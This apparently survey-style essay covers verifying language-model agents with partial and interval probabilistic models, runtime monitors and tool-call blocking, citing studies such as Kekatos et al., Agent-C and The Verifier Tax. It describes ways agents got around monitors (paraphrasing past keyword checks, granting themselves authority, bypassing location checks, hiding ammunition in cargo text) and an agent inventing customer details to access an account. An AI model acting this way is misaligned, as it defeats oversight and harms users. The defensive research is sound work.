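A Markov chain is a graph in which each transition has a fixed probability, and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) allows the labels in such a chain to be true, false or unknown. Each run then satisfies the property, violates it or leaves it undecided, and the checker compares the total probability of these runs with a threshold.

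Suppose the file agent's owner knows exactly how often its orchestrator sends each kind of reply. For 93 per cent of requests it sends a fixed reply with no personal data, and for 2 per cent it sends a fixed reply that includes the user's address. The language model writes the other 5 per cent of replies, so the label "personal data in reply" is unknown for those. The owner wants to know whether enough replies are free of personal data.

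Arora and Rao's algorithm runs the ordinary checker PRISM at most twice, first counting every unknown label against the property and then in its favour, as in three-valued checking without probabilities. Here the first run gives 93 per cent and the second 98 per cent.

| Claim about replies without personal data | First run (93%) | Second run (98%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | holds | not needed | true |
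| at least 95% | fails | holds | unknown |
| at least 99% | fails | fails | false |

The published definition is wrong when the violating runs have a total probability of exactly 1 − θ. It makes "at least θ" true if the satisfying runs have a total probability of at least θ, and false if the violating runs have a total probability of at least 1 − θ. For a threshold of 98 per cent, the violating 2 per cent equals 1 − θ, so the definition gives false. But if all of the language model's replies turned out to be free of personal data, exactly 98 per cent of all replies would be, and the claim would be true. If nothing is unknown and exactly 98 per cent of runs satisfy the property, the definition makes the claim both true and false. Both problems disappear if "false" requires the violating runs to have a total probability greater than 1 − θ. The algorithm already does this, because it returns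 false only when the satisfying and undecided runs together have a total probability below θ.

Arora and Rao also try the method on a short program that calls an unverified function. The program sets a variable a to the sum of a random number from 1 to 5 and another from 1 to 10. If the sum is even, it sets b to 10. Otherwise, it sets b to the function's return value. It then sets a to 5 if the sum is a multiple of three, and to 10 if not. The property to check is that b differs from 10 until a equals 10.

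There are 50 equally likely pairs of random numbers:

- In 5 pairs the sum is 10, so the property holds at once.
- In 20 pairs the sum is another even number, so b becomes 10 too early and the property fails.
- In 8 pairs the sum is an odd multiple of three, so a never becomes 10 and the property fails.
- In the other 17 pairs the result depends on the function.

The property therefore holds with a probability between 10 and 44 per cent. The claim that at least half of runs satisfy it is false, whatever the function does.

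This works because the random numbers have known probabilities and only the function's result is missing. In the file agent, the owner also doesn't know how likely the language model is to search, reply or request a deletion, so the owner can't assign probabilities to the transitions.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range of probabilities. The checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities that the property holds, given any values within those ranges. The answer is true or false if both are on the same side of the threshold, and unknown if the threshold lies between them.

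In the refined model of the file agent, the orchestrator calls the language model at most three times per request. Suppose that each call leads to a deletion request with a probability between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and that the language model can otherwise search or reply with any probability. The overall probability of a deletion request is lowest, at 0.5 per cent, if the first call has a 0.5 per cent probability and the language model otherwise replies. It is highest, at 1 − 0.98³ or about 5.9 per cent, if each call has a 2 per cent probability and the language model never replies before the limit. So "at most 10 per cent of requests lead to a deletion request" is true, "at most 3 per cent" is unknown, and "at most 0.1 per cent" is false.

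Ranges also arise when a modeller merges states to make a chain smaller, as in the abstract Markov chains of Joost-Pieter Katoen and colleagues. If one original state leads to failure with 1 per cent probability and another with 4 per cent, the merged state gets a range of 1 to 4 per cent. As Arora and Rao explain, an unknown answer then means that merging lost too much information and the modeller should use a finer abstraction. For the language model, a finer abstraction helps only if somebody can measure or prove narrower ranges for the new states.

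A probability range from 0 to 1 carries the same information as a may-transition. A lower bound above zero means the step is definitely possible, as a must-transition does, and also gives its minimum probability. Some tools accept only lower bounds above zero. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) requires them for every possible transition, because the checking algorithms it uses work only when the set of possible transitions is known. That rules out a range such as 0 to 2 per cent, which the owner would need for a language model that may never request a deletion.

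The models are interval Markov decision processes, which also contain choices that have no probabilities. In the file agent, the person's decision to approve or refuse a deletion could be such a choice. The checker then computes the result for the worst possible sequence of decisions, so nobody has to estimate how often people approve deletions.

### Measuring a network's errors

Most of the relevant experience with obtaining these ranges concerns networks that interpret camera images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They ran it on images with known positions and counted how often it gave each estimate at each position. They then used these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain that also included a model of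 the controller and the aircraft.

Earlier work had pooled all the images, but Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones because TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and only 54 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming a probability of at least 90 per cent that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

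| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest chance of error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| pooled images throughout | 30.7% |

An operator who relied on the pooled figure would badly overestimate the danger on a bright day and underestimate it in the dark.

They also prove a rule for lighting that changes in an unpredictable order. Suppose that an aircraft whose position meets some condition at the start of a stretch, bright or dark, has a probability of error of at most ε during that stretch, and that it still meets the condition afterwards if it avoids an error. Then the chance of an error in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order. For TaxiNet they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 per cent after only five stretches, too high to be useful.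 The rule works better for a simulated race car. On straight track the bound stays at zero for any length, given a suitable start. On tracks of straight segments and right turns ε is 0.13, but allowing left turns raises it to 0.74.

Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", since the models are simplified. Another reason for caution is that each probability is a single observed frequency, with no margin for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. The answer can therefore be wrong even if the checker's arithmetic is exact.

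Cleaveland and colleagues add that margin for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle ahead. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and build the range for each bin in two steps.

1. They count how often the network detects the obstacle in that bin and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. This is a cautious confidence interval, meaning that it contains the true average rate with at least the stated confidence.
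2. They widen the interval, because detection gets easier as the car approaches and the average for a bin doesn't cover every distance in it. To decide how much to widen it, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how far the curve rises within the bin.

All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. For 95 per cent confidence in a model with 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875 per cent. Adding bins therefore widens the intervals and leaves less data for each bin, but using fewer bins means more widening in the second step.

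The method was tested in a driving simulator, with 181,000 images from 500 approaches at constant speed. The car crashed in 330 of a further 500 runs with the braking system on, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The calculated range for the chance of stopping safely agreed with this result for every bin width tested. The range from an older method, which used plain frequencies, did not agree with it for any of them.

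The guarantee assumes that the true detection rate changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. The paper doesn't prove this, but reports that it largely held in tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals also assume independent trials, but neighbouring images from the same approach look much alike, so the 181,000 images may contain much less information than 181,000 independent trials would.

The second step is the harder one to copy for the file agent. Distance is a single number, and detection improves fairly smoothly as the car gets closer. But two conversations that differ by one word can lead the language model to different actions, so no obvious curve describes how much its behaviour varies within a group of conversations.

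### Moving to a new environment

A confidence interval covers only the conditions in which somebody collected the data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a check on whether the old ranges still fit somewhere new. Their guarantee uses three numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | the chance that the original data produced ranges that miss the true probabilities |
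| β | the highest chance of failure for any probabilities within the ranges |
| γ | the remaining doubt, after seeing new data, that the new environment fits the ranges |

In the original environment, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, with confidence 1 − α. In a new environment, the confidence becomes 1 − γ. The calculation of γ starts by treating all possible probabilities in each state as equally likely, updates this belief with data from the new environment, and draws random samples from the result. The confidence for each state is the share of samples that fall within the ranges from the original environment.

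In one experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a waypoint that it can locate only roughly. The checker guaranteed at least a 58 per cent chance of success. In four new datasets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and confidence in this guarantee was between 65 and 78 per cent. The experimenters then shifted the position estimates in ten further environments, where the agent succeeded in only 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs. The guarantee was therefore false in all ten, and confidence in it was zero each time. They left out environments with smaller shifts, where a warning would be hardest to get right, because they couldn't establish whether the guarantee still held there.

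The confidence figures in this experiment are medians over all states. Peper and colleagues prove their theorem for the most conservative version of the method, which uses the worst state, but in practice a few states with little data made that figure too low. A median of 70 per cent means that half the states fit at least that well. The others may fit badly, and the agent could spend most of its time in them. The median is good for detecting a changed environment, but an owner shouldn't read it as the confidence in the safety claim.

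Wider ranges are more likely to fit the new environment, but they allow worse behaviour, so the guaranteed chance of success falls. This guaranteed chance can also be low just because the model is coarse. In a small test with the same agent, halving the width of the squares on the map raised it from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

### Chains built from a language model's choices

The file agent's owner might want to skip the statistics and read the probabilities directly off the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* comes close to this. Its tool builds a task's reachable states from the language model's choices and checks the result with Storm. The tool needs the same output every time for the same prompt, so the researchers fixed the random seed that determines the language model's word choices. All the randomness in the resulting Markov chain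 comes from the task, whose rules they know.

In one task, the agent must cross a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Four of the five language models had a 96 to 98 per cent probability of falling in, compared with 18 per cent for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, a version of Mistral, never fell in. But Storm's analysis showed that it could reach only four squares, so it had no chance of getting to the goal, which is six moves from the start. In another task, three of the five were certain to run a taxi out of fuel. All five were small open models, and current ones would probably do much better.

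These results are exact, with no sampling error, but each applies only to one language model with one seed and one prompt wording. Most agents in use pick their words partly at random. The tool can't yet handle such agents because the software it uses to run language models doesn't provide next-word probabilities. It also works only for tasks without memory, so it can't handle the file agent.

Other researchers estimate the chain from recorded runs of a whole agent. Koohestani's (2025) tool, *AgentGuard*, counts an agent's transitions while it works, updates a Markov decision process with the observed frequencies, and uses Storm to recalculate the results. For an agent that fixes software bugs, the tool could estimate the chance of success or the expected number of further steps, and alert a person if the agent seems to be stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have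 to define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of the predictions' accuracy. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) groups AgentGuard with other monitors that provide local safeguards but leave open how to combine those safeguards with the rest of a safety case.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chain before the agent goes into use. For example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. At each step, the monitor calculates the probability that the robot will keep to this rule. If it is 86 per cent and the owner requires 90, the monitor adds a warning to the language model's input. In tests with simulated household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by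 up to 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

They also tested the monitor on a self-driving system that contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At the setting that raised no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to act on.

ProbGuard formally guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is within a chosen margin of the true one, at a chosen level of confidence. But the number of runs needed can be enormous. In driving, small errors in the probability of each step can grow by a factor of ten million or more over a whole journey. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, which they state is well below what the guarantee requires. The warnings were still useful, but the guarantee does not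 cover the percentages behind them.

The method also makes it hard to see how much data is behind a probability. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every step that the modeller considers possible, so that it doesn't treat unseen steps as impossible. If a state has two possible next steps and the agent has visited it once, the step it took gets a probability of 67 per cent and the other gets 33 per cent. Two million visits could produce the same numbers. A 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval would make the lack of evidence clear, because for the single visit it would run from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

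Both tools assume that the next step depends only on the agent's current abstract state. A language model's next step can depend on anything in the conversation, so a single probability for *choosing* would average over very different situations. More runs would make that average more precise, but it could still be far off for any particular conversation. A definite answer from the three-valued model avoids this problem because the model's completions can behave differently in each conversation.

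### When inputs shift, or somebody chooses them

The main objection to all these methods is that a frequency describes only the inputs on which it was measured. A change in the light raised TaxiNet's chance of error from 3 to 55 per cent. A language model's inputs can change as much when the agent gets a new group of users, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the model fails.

The usual reply is that ranges and confidence levels limit the claim. "At most three deletion requests per million, with 95 per cent confidence, for requests like those in the test" remains true even if the inputs later change. This works well for small samples, but when the inputs change, the owner still has to find out whether the new ones resemble the old ones. Peper and colleagues' check can help with that, but it first needs data from the new environment.

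The reply mostly fails against an attacker, who needs only the worst input. An attacker who finds one document that makes the language model request a deletion can send it every day, so the rate in ordinary use matters very little. Watson and colleagues' rule covers an opponent who chooses the order of bright and dark stretches, but not one who adds fog. Unmeasured conditions need a probability range from 0 to 1 unless a proof narrows it.

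Attackers can also make several safeguards fail together. Suppose the owner uses two filters for personal data, and each misses 10 per cent of cases. Both would miss only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but could miss 10 per cent if they had the same blind spot. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates upper bounds on the chance of a policy violation that hold for every possible correlation between such errors. On benchmarks for agents that use tools and command lines, its method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. The bounds don't assume independence, but they still depend on each filter's error rate, which an attacker can also raise.

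### When to leave the answer unknown

A probability is useful if the inputs come from a stable source and the owner can tolerate an occasional failure. The owner of the file agent can use it to estimate how many approval requests to expect each week, or how often ordinary users will receive a reply containing someone's address. "Unknown" is the better answer if outsiders can choose the inputs, if nobody has data from the place where the agent will run, or if a single failure would be a disaster. In those cases, people might think a small probability was based on evidence that doesn't exist, and be tempted to multiply it by other small probabilities.

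The owner can combine measured probabilities with unrestricted behaviour in one model. Suppose 2 per cent of requests make the agent read files that outsiders can edit. For those, the modeller assumes the language model may do anything. For the other 98 per cent, tests show that at most one request in a thousand leads to a deletion request. The total is then at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. "At most 5 per cent of requests lead to a deletion request" is therefore true, with the confidence level of the tests, and "at most 1 per cent" is unknown. An attacker could raise the 2 per cent share by sending more of these files, so the orchestrator has to enforce it as a limit, for example by refusing to open more of them once the agent reaches it.

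## What can be settled only while the agent runs?

A measured probability describes many requests, but the owner may want to know whether the current request is going wrong. A monitor is a program that reads the events of a run as they happen and checks them against a property. It needs no model of the agent, so it works even though nobody can describe the language model. Monitors often give a third answer too, but it doesn't mean the same as "unknown" in model checking.

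### When the run is not over

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, while a monitor has only ever seen a finite part of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the value of a formula after a finite run by considering every way the run could continue:

- The formula is true if every continuation satisfies it.
- It is false if no continuation satisfies it.
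- Otherwise it is inconclusive.

One example is a C++ program that must not start a thread until it has finished initialising. This property becomes permanently false if a thread starts first and permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, the answer is inconclusive, and a monitor that can answer only true or false would have to give a misleading answer.

A tool can build such a monitor from the formula automatically:

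1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts the runs satisfying the formula, and another that accepts the runs violating it.
2. In each automaton, discard the states from which it can't accept any continuation.
3. As events arrive, keep track of the states that each automaton could be in.
4. If the "violating" automaton has no state left, return true. If the "satisfying" automaton has none left, return false. Otherwise, return inconclusive.

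This monitor gives a definite verdict at the earliest possible event, and later events can't change that verdict. In the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice the monitors are small. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for formulas from a well-known collection of real specifications, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

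### Two reasons for not knowing

The property "the agent never deletes a file" shows the difference between the two kinds of unknown. It is unknown in the three-valued model because nobody knows whether the language model ever requests a deletion. It is inconclusive for a monitor watching one run because the agent could still delete a file later in that run.

| | Unknown from a partial model | Inconclusive from a monitor |
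|---|---|---|
| What is missing | facts about the agent | the rest of the run |
| What the definition considers | completions of the model | continuations of the run |
| What could settle it | evidence about the language model | further events |
| What a definite answer describes | the agent | one run |

(The "completions" row follows the thorough semantics.)

A monitor can be inconclusive even when we understand the system completely. The upload program has four states and no unknowns, but while it is in *sending*, nobody can say whether a given upload will finish. More facts about the program wouldn't help, because both outcomes are possible.

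Repeated actions don't settle the matter either. As Bauer and colleagues point out, a monitor sees only part of the agent's state, so five searches in a row don't show that the language model could go on searching forever, whereas a lasso in a complete model would.

### Properties that no monitor can settle

Suppose the file agent serves one request after another, and the owner wants to monitor "every request is eventually answered". If a request is waiting, the agent may still answer it. If the agent has answered every request so far, the next one may wait forever. Every finite run therefore has a continuation that satisfies the property and another that violates it, so the monitor always returns "inconclusive". The same is true of "p happens infinitely often".

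Bauer and colleagues found that 43 of the 97 usable formulas in the collection (44 in another passage) produce a monitor that never reaches a verdict.

Even a property that a monitor can settle may remain undecided on a particular run. A monitor can refute "every deletion is approved" as soon as it sees an unapproved deletion, but it can never confirm the property, because another deletion may follow. Conversely, it can confirm "the agent eventually deletes a file" when it sees a deletion, but it can never refute it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued version of LTL that returns "presumably true" for a safety property that the run hasn't violated and "presumably false" for a goal that it hasn't reached yet. Both verdicts can still change, but they are more informative than a single "inconclusive".

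*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives a new proof of the classic theorem that every linear-time property is a safety property combined with a liveness property. A monitor can detect violations only of the safety part, so an owner who wants to catch unanswered requests has to add a deadline. Because the longest run in the refined model takes twelve steps, a suitable property is "every request is answered within twelve steps". This is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation at the thirteenth step.

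### Giving the monitor a model

A monitor without a model must allow for every sequence of events, including ones that the agent's code rules out. In runtime verification under assumptions, the monitor has a model of the system and considers only the continuations that the model permits. It can then reach a verdict earlier, and sometimes one that it could never reach without the model.

The table shows this for "the agent deletes no file while handling this request".

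| Where the run has got to, with no deletion so far unless stated | Monitor alone | Monitor with the refined model |
|---|---|---|
| *first call* | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| *waiting* | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| *deleted* | false | false |
| *limit* | inconclusive | true |
| *answered* | inconclusive | true |

At *limit*, the orchestrator can only send its fixed reply, so the monitor can return true before the user has received anything. The monitor adds no information about "every request is eventually answered", because checking the refined model already settled it before the run began.

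The monitor needs only the may-transitions to reach definite verdicts, since they include every step that the real agent can take. The must-transitions help to explain why a verdict is inconclusive. In *waiting*, the outcome is open whatever the language model is like, because the person can approve this deletion or refuse it and every later one. In *first call*, the outcome may already be settled. If the language model never requests deletions, no continuation contains one, and the verdict is inconclusive only because the owner does not know this. Evidence about the language model could therefore allow an earlier definite verdict at *first call* but not at *waiting*.

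All these verdicts depend on the model being right. If the real agent takes a step that the model excludes, the monitor should report it, and the owner should disregard any verdict that relied on the model.

### Watching an assumption

A report of this kind is useful in itself, because proofs about the agent depend on the same model. For example, the proof that every deletion is approved assumes that the orchestrator never skips the approval step. A monitor can record every deletion in the file system and look for a matching approval. If it finds a deletion without an approval, that interface assumption is false and the proof no longer applies to the agent.

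Such a monitor can refute the assumption but never confirm it, even after a year without alarms. Some assumptions need a deadline before a monitor can check them at all. For example, a monitor can't refute "The person always responds eventually" because a response may still arrive.

The monitor may also lack information it needs. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives a monitor separate verdicts for properties that are still open and for properties that are undefined from its point of view. Two further verdicts combine these: "unknown, but it will never be violated" and "unknown, but it will never be satisfied". Suppose the file agent has sent a reply and the monitor can't determine whether it contains personal data. The monitor can no longer establish that "no reply ever contains personal data" is true, but a later reply with an obvious phone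 number could still show that it is false. The verdict is then "unknown, but it will never be satisfied".

### Monitors for language-model agents

Three recent monitors check each tool call before the orchestrator carries it out. They compare the run with fixed rules, whereas the monitors AgentGuard and ProbGuard estimate the probability of a violation.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate verdicts of these approaches. It deals with agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations and supply movements. In one scenario, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable on its own, but the free text in the cargo list mentions ammunition, which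 an aircraft with that marking may not carry.

Separate monitors check where things are, what has already happened and what the text means. Each returns one of four verdicts, which from best to worst are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The overall verdict is the worst that any monitor returns, as with Kleene's "and", but there are two middle values instead of one.

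"Presumably" here means that the evidence came from a heuristic, such as a keyword match. It doesn't mean that the run is unfinished, because the rules refer only to the past and present. Kekatos and colleagues note that a rule about the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", would reintroduce uncertainty about the rest of the run. Each verdict would then have to record both kinds of uncertainty separately.

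They tested the monitor on nine attacks and nine harmless runs in each of two military settings, with the same results in both:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| A check of each call on its own | 67% | 33% |
| Any one of the three monitors | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair | 33% | 0% |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 11% | 0% |
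| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |

The second setting copied the structure of the first, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. In 400 randomly varied runs per setting, the full monitor missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that an attacker could get past the keyword matching by paraphrasing.

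They also looked for ways around the monitor and found two that matter for any proof about an agent's interface. Three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere bypassed the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a rule required, and then act on it. They fixed both faults, the second by recording who issued each authority. Because the rules were already correct, the researchers conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools as well as the rules.

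*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call. A developer writes a rule such as "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". A constraint solver checks whether the proposed call would break the rule, given the earlier calls and the current state of the database. If it would, the language model has to generate something else. Agent-C can redo a single argument with an open model, but requests a new call from a closed one.

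On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C achieved 100 per cent compliance with the rules, as one would expect from a check that lets only compliant actions through. More surprisingly, the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5, both since superseded. For the open model Qwen3-32B on the shop tasks, it rose from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent.

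*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks runs before they finish. Before each tool call, its monitor adds the proposed call to the run so far and checks for a definite violation. A rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" can't fail before the end, so the monitor evaluates it only when the run is over. The rule is then either true or false, because AgentLTL's language describes finite runs.

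### Block, allow or ask?

The orchestrator can refuse a call that would make a safety property false, so the violation never occurs in the run. If the orchestrator always refuses the calls that the monitor flags, the owner can treat the monitor as part of the code and delete the blocked transitions from the partial model. Refusing tool calls can't enforce a goal, though, because it doesn't make the language model reply.

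An inconclusive verdict is harder to act on, and the right response depends on the reason for it.

| Why the verdict is open | Example | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has gone wrong yet | every deletion so far had approval | allow |
| The agent hasn't reached a goal yet | the user is still waiting for a reply | allow, up to a deadline |
| The evidence is weak | a keyword suggests that a reply contains an address | ask a person, or block |
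| The monitor can't see the relevant fact | a tool doesn't report which files it changed | ask a person, or block if the effect is irreversible |

Blocking on every inconclusive verdict would stop the agent at its first step, because a rule such as "every deletion is approved" stays inconclusive as long as the agent obeys it. When the evidence is weak, Kekatos and colleagues let the operator choose whether to refer a presumed violation to a person or refuse it outright. Refusing stopped the one attack in nine that referral let through. It blocked no harmless calls in their tests, but it would with a less accurate keyword list.

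Asking a person avoids some of those refusals, but it takes time and works only if the person has the information the monitor lacked. A person reading a reply can probably tell whether it contains an address, but may be no more able than the monitor to determine which files a tool changed.

Stopping an agent can also do harm, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run halfway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state. They tested two responses to rule violations on seven language models, using artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. One blocks a violating call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. The other ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The average compliance score was 0.76 without a monitor, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 with forced endings. According to the published scores, forced endings were the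 worst of the three settings for three models, although the paper's text says four. Warnings helped five of the seven models but could not guarantee compliance, since an agent could still break the rule by repeating the call.

### What does blocking cost?

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) has the most discouraging result about blocking. According to its abstract, a verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both successfully and safely. The study covered 2,970 runs on τ-bench with two small open models.

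It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruined the agents' work, but the detailed results don't support that. These are the percentages of tasks completed without a verifier and with one that knew the rules:

| Model and tasks | Completed, without | Completed, with | Completed safely, without | Completed safely, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
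| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Safe completion was close to zero without the verifier, which raised it slightly in three of the four cases. The clearest drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The 94 per cent figure also applies to only one model, on the shop tasks. Most of that model's violations there involved invented customer or order details. In one run without a verifier, a user declined to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier might not have stopped this, because its instructions were to approve every customer search. A high interception rate is therefore weak evidence that the verifier would stop violations it wasn't instructed to check for.

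The verifier was also the same language model as the agent, so the two may have missed the same errors. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result. The larger problem was that agents rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection.

Dantas and colleagues say the finding rests on this single study and needs independent replication. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark suggest that blocking can work better. Its solver can check a customer's identity against the database, and it makes the language model try again before anything reaches a tool. In the simulated evacuations of Kekatos and colleagues, a scripted planner used the reason for each refusal to choose its next step, and it still completed 80.5 per cent of the missions in which the monitor had refused a call.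 Neither result is a replication, since the models, rules and checks all differed. Running a language-model verifier and a solver on the same agents with the same rules would show how much of the difference comes from the checker.
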